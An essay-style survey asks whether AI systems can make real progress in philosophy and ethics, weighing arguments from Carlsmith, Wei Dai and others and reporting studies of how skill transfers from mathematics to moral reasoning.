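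In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives several reasons for optimism. Evolution selected people for reproductive success rather than correct philosophical views, but this produced a general ability to reason that people later used for philosophy. Training AI on mathematics and science might have a similar side effect. Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

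The essay also presents a plan by Carl Shulman in which developers would build many AI systems that reason in different ways. Some might trust intuitions about particular cases, while others might prefer simple theories. The developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the most successful ones moral questions.

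Suppose the AI systems with a strong preference for simple theories did best in physics. In ethics, that preference might lead them to favor the principle that one should always maximize total happiness. Critics object that this principle is too simple, since it could require a surgeon to kill one healthy person to save five with the organs. Success in physics would not show whether the critics are right. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning may not be enough in ethics without the right starting intuitions, but expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions from their training texts.

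A reader commenting on the essay at the research organization Forethought suggested adjusting for the differences between checkable and uncheckable subjects by asking whether the principles an AI system reasons by are plausible in themselves. This is sensible, but it brings back reflective equilibrium, because people would have to weigh the system's principles against their own judgments. The track record in mathematics would then be only one consideration.

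Carlsmith's 2026 essay raises the deeper worry that the right way to extend moral concepts to new cases may depend on facts about human beings, whereas all rational beings might come to do mathematics in much the same way. If so, teaching ethics to an AI system would be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them algebra. A system could be excellent at mathematics and reason just as carefully about ethics, but reach conclusions that no human would endorse on reflection.

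Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these questions for many years, is more pessimistic. He argues that people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does. If so, developers know roughly what to train for in science but not in philosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he asks why almost nobody else works on making AI systems competent at philosophy. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* is an interview with him about whether the wisdom of AI systems will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

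One reply, made in a LessWrong comment on Carlsmith's earlier essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is that science also depends on conceptual progress. If so, companies that want AI scientists would have to train this ability anyway. But Carlsmith's definition already allows for conceptual progress in science. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, and physicists could test its predictions. Training on such cases rewards concepts that pass tests, and ethics has no comparable tests.

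Cooper and colleagues provide some evidence on how far abilities carry over. They had AI models rate critiques of philosophical arguments and compared the results with one expert's ratings. Random guessing had an error score of 0.173, while GPT-5, the best model, scored 0.080 (lower is better). Models that were stronger in general tended to do better, which suggests that general ability helps. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It changed the score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it did not carry over. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may be different.

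*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer directly by training copies of one small model in different ways. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems each copy solved and how often an AI judge preferred its conversation to a standard model's, adjusted for length.

| Training | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 71.6 | 4.3 |
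| Mathematics problems, rewarded for correct answers | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, rewarded by a model of human preferences | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved conversational ability considerably, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. Conversation also differs from philosophy. Developers could use a preference model to train for conversation, but a similar model for ethics would reward whatever moral views its raters already had.

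Tests of models' moral reasoning have produced mixed results. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models did poorly, but reports that models have substantial moral knowledge and that even some smaller ones reason well when asked in a suitable way. It also cites a finding that an AI model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise, though seeming expert to readers is weak evidence that an answer is right.

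Proofs like Arrow's are the part of moral philosophy where mathematical ability should help most. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing*, describes an informal trial in which Claude produced three impossibility proofs about ethics. The writer found one somewhat interesting, though its conclusion seemed obvious. The conclusion of another followed entirely from a definition. The third was a trivial special case of a theorem Amartya Sen published in 1970. According to the post, the mathematics is usually easy, and the hard part is finding axioms whose conflict teaches people something. Finding them requires a judgment of significance, so a system that is good only at proving things would lack the most important ability.

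A commenter on the post found AI models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, even at inventing proofs and counterexamples, and suggested this was because they learn from a lot of bad philosophy but very little bad mathematics. Neither the post nor the comment names the models, and newer ones may do better. However, in *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) wrote in October that he still knew of no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. He expects this to change, first in areas such as decision theory where people can verify results. In other areas, he thinks AI systems could compare thousands of combinations of views to work out which positions can reach a rational equilibrium.

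*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype philosophy system that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. It breaks each argument into premises and a conclusion, records objections, and uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalized. Lean can confirm that "eating pork is wrong" follows from the principle about suffering and a premise about pigs, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the principle. Clay is asking philosophers to help work out what would make the system's philosophy a success.

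AI systems' judgments about which theorems matter could forecast their progress in ethics better than the number of theorems they have proved. Like ethical judgments, these can't be formally checked, but mathematicians can at least compare them with later theorems and later use. If systems became much better at proving theorems but not at recognizing which ones matter, that would be evidence against mathematical success carrying over to ethics. If they improved at both, the case for optimism would be stronger, though Carlsmith's worry about starting points would remain.
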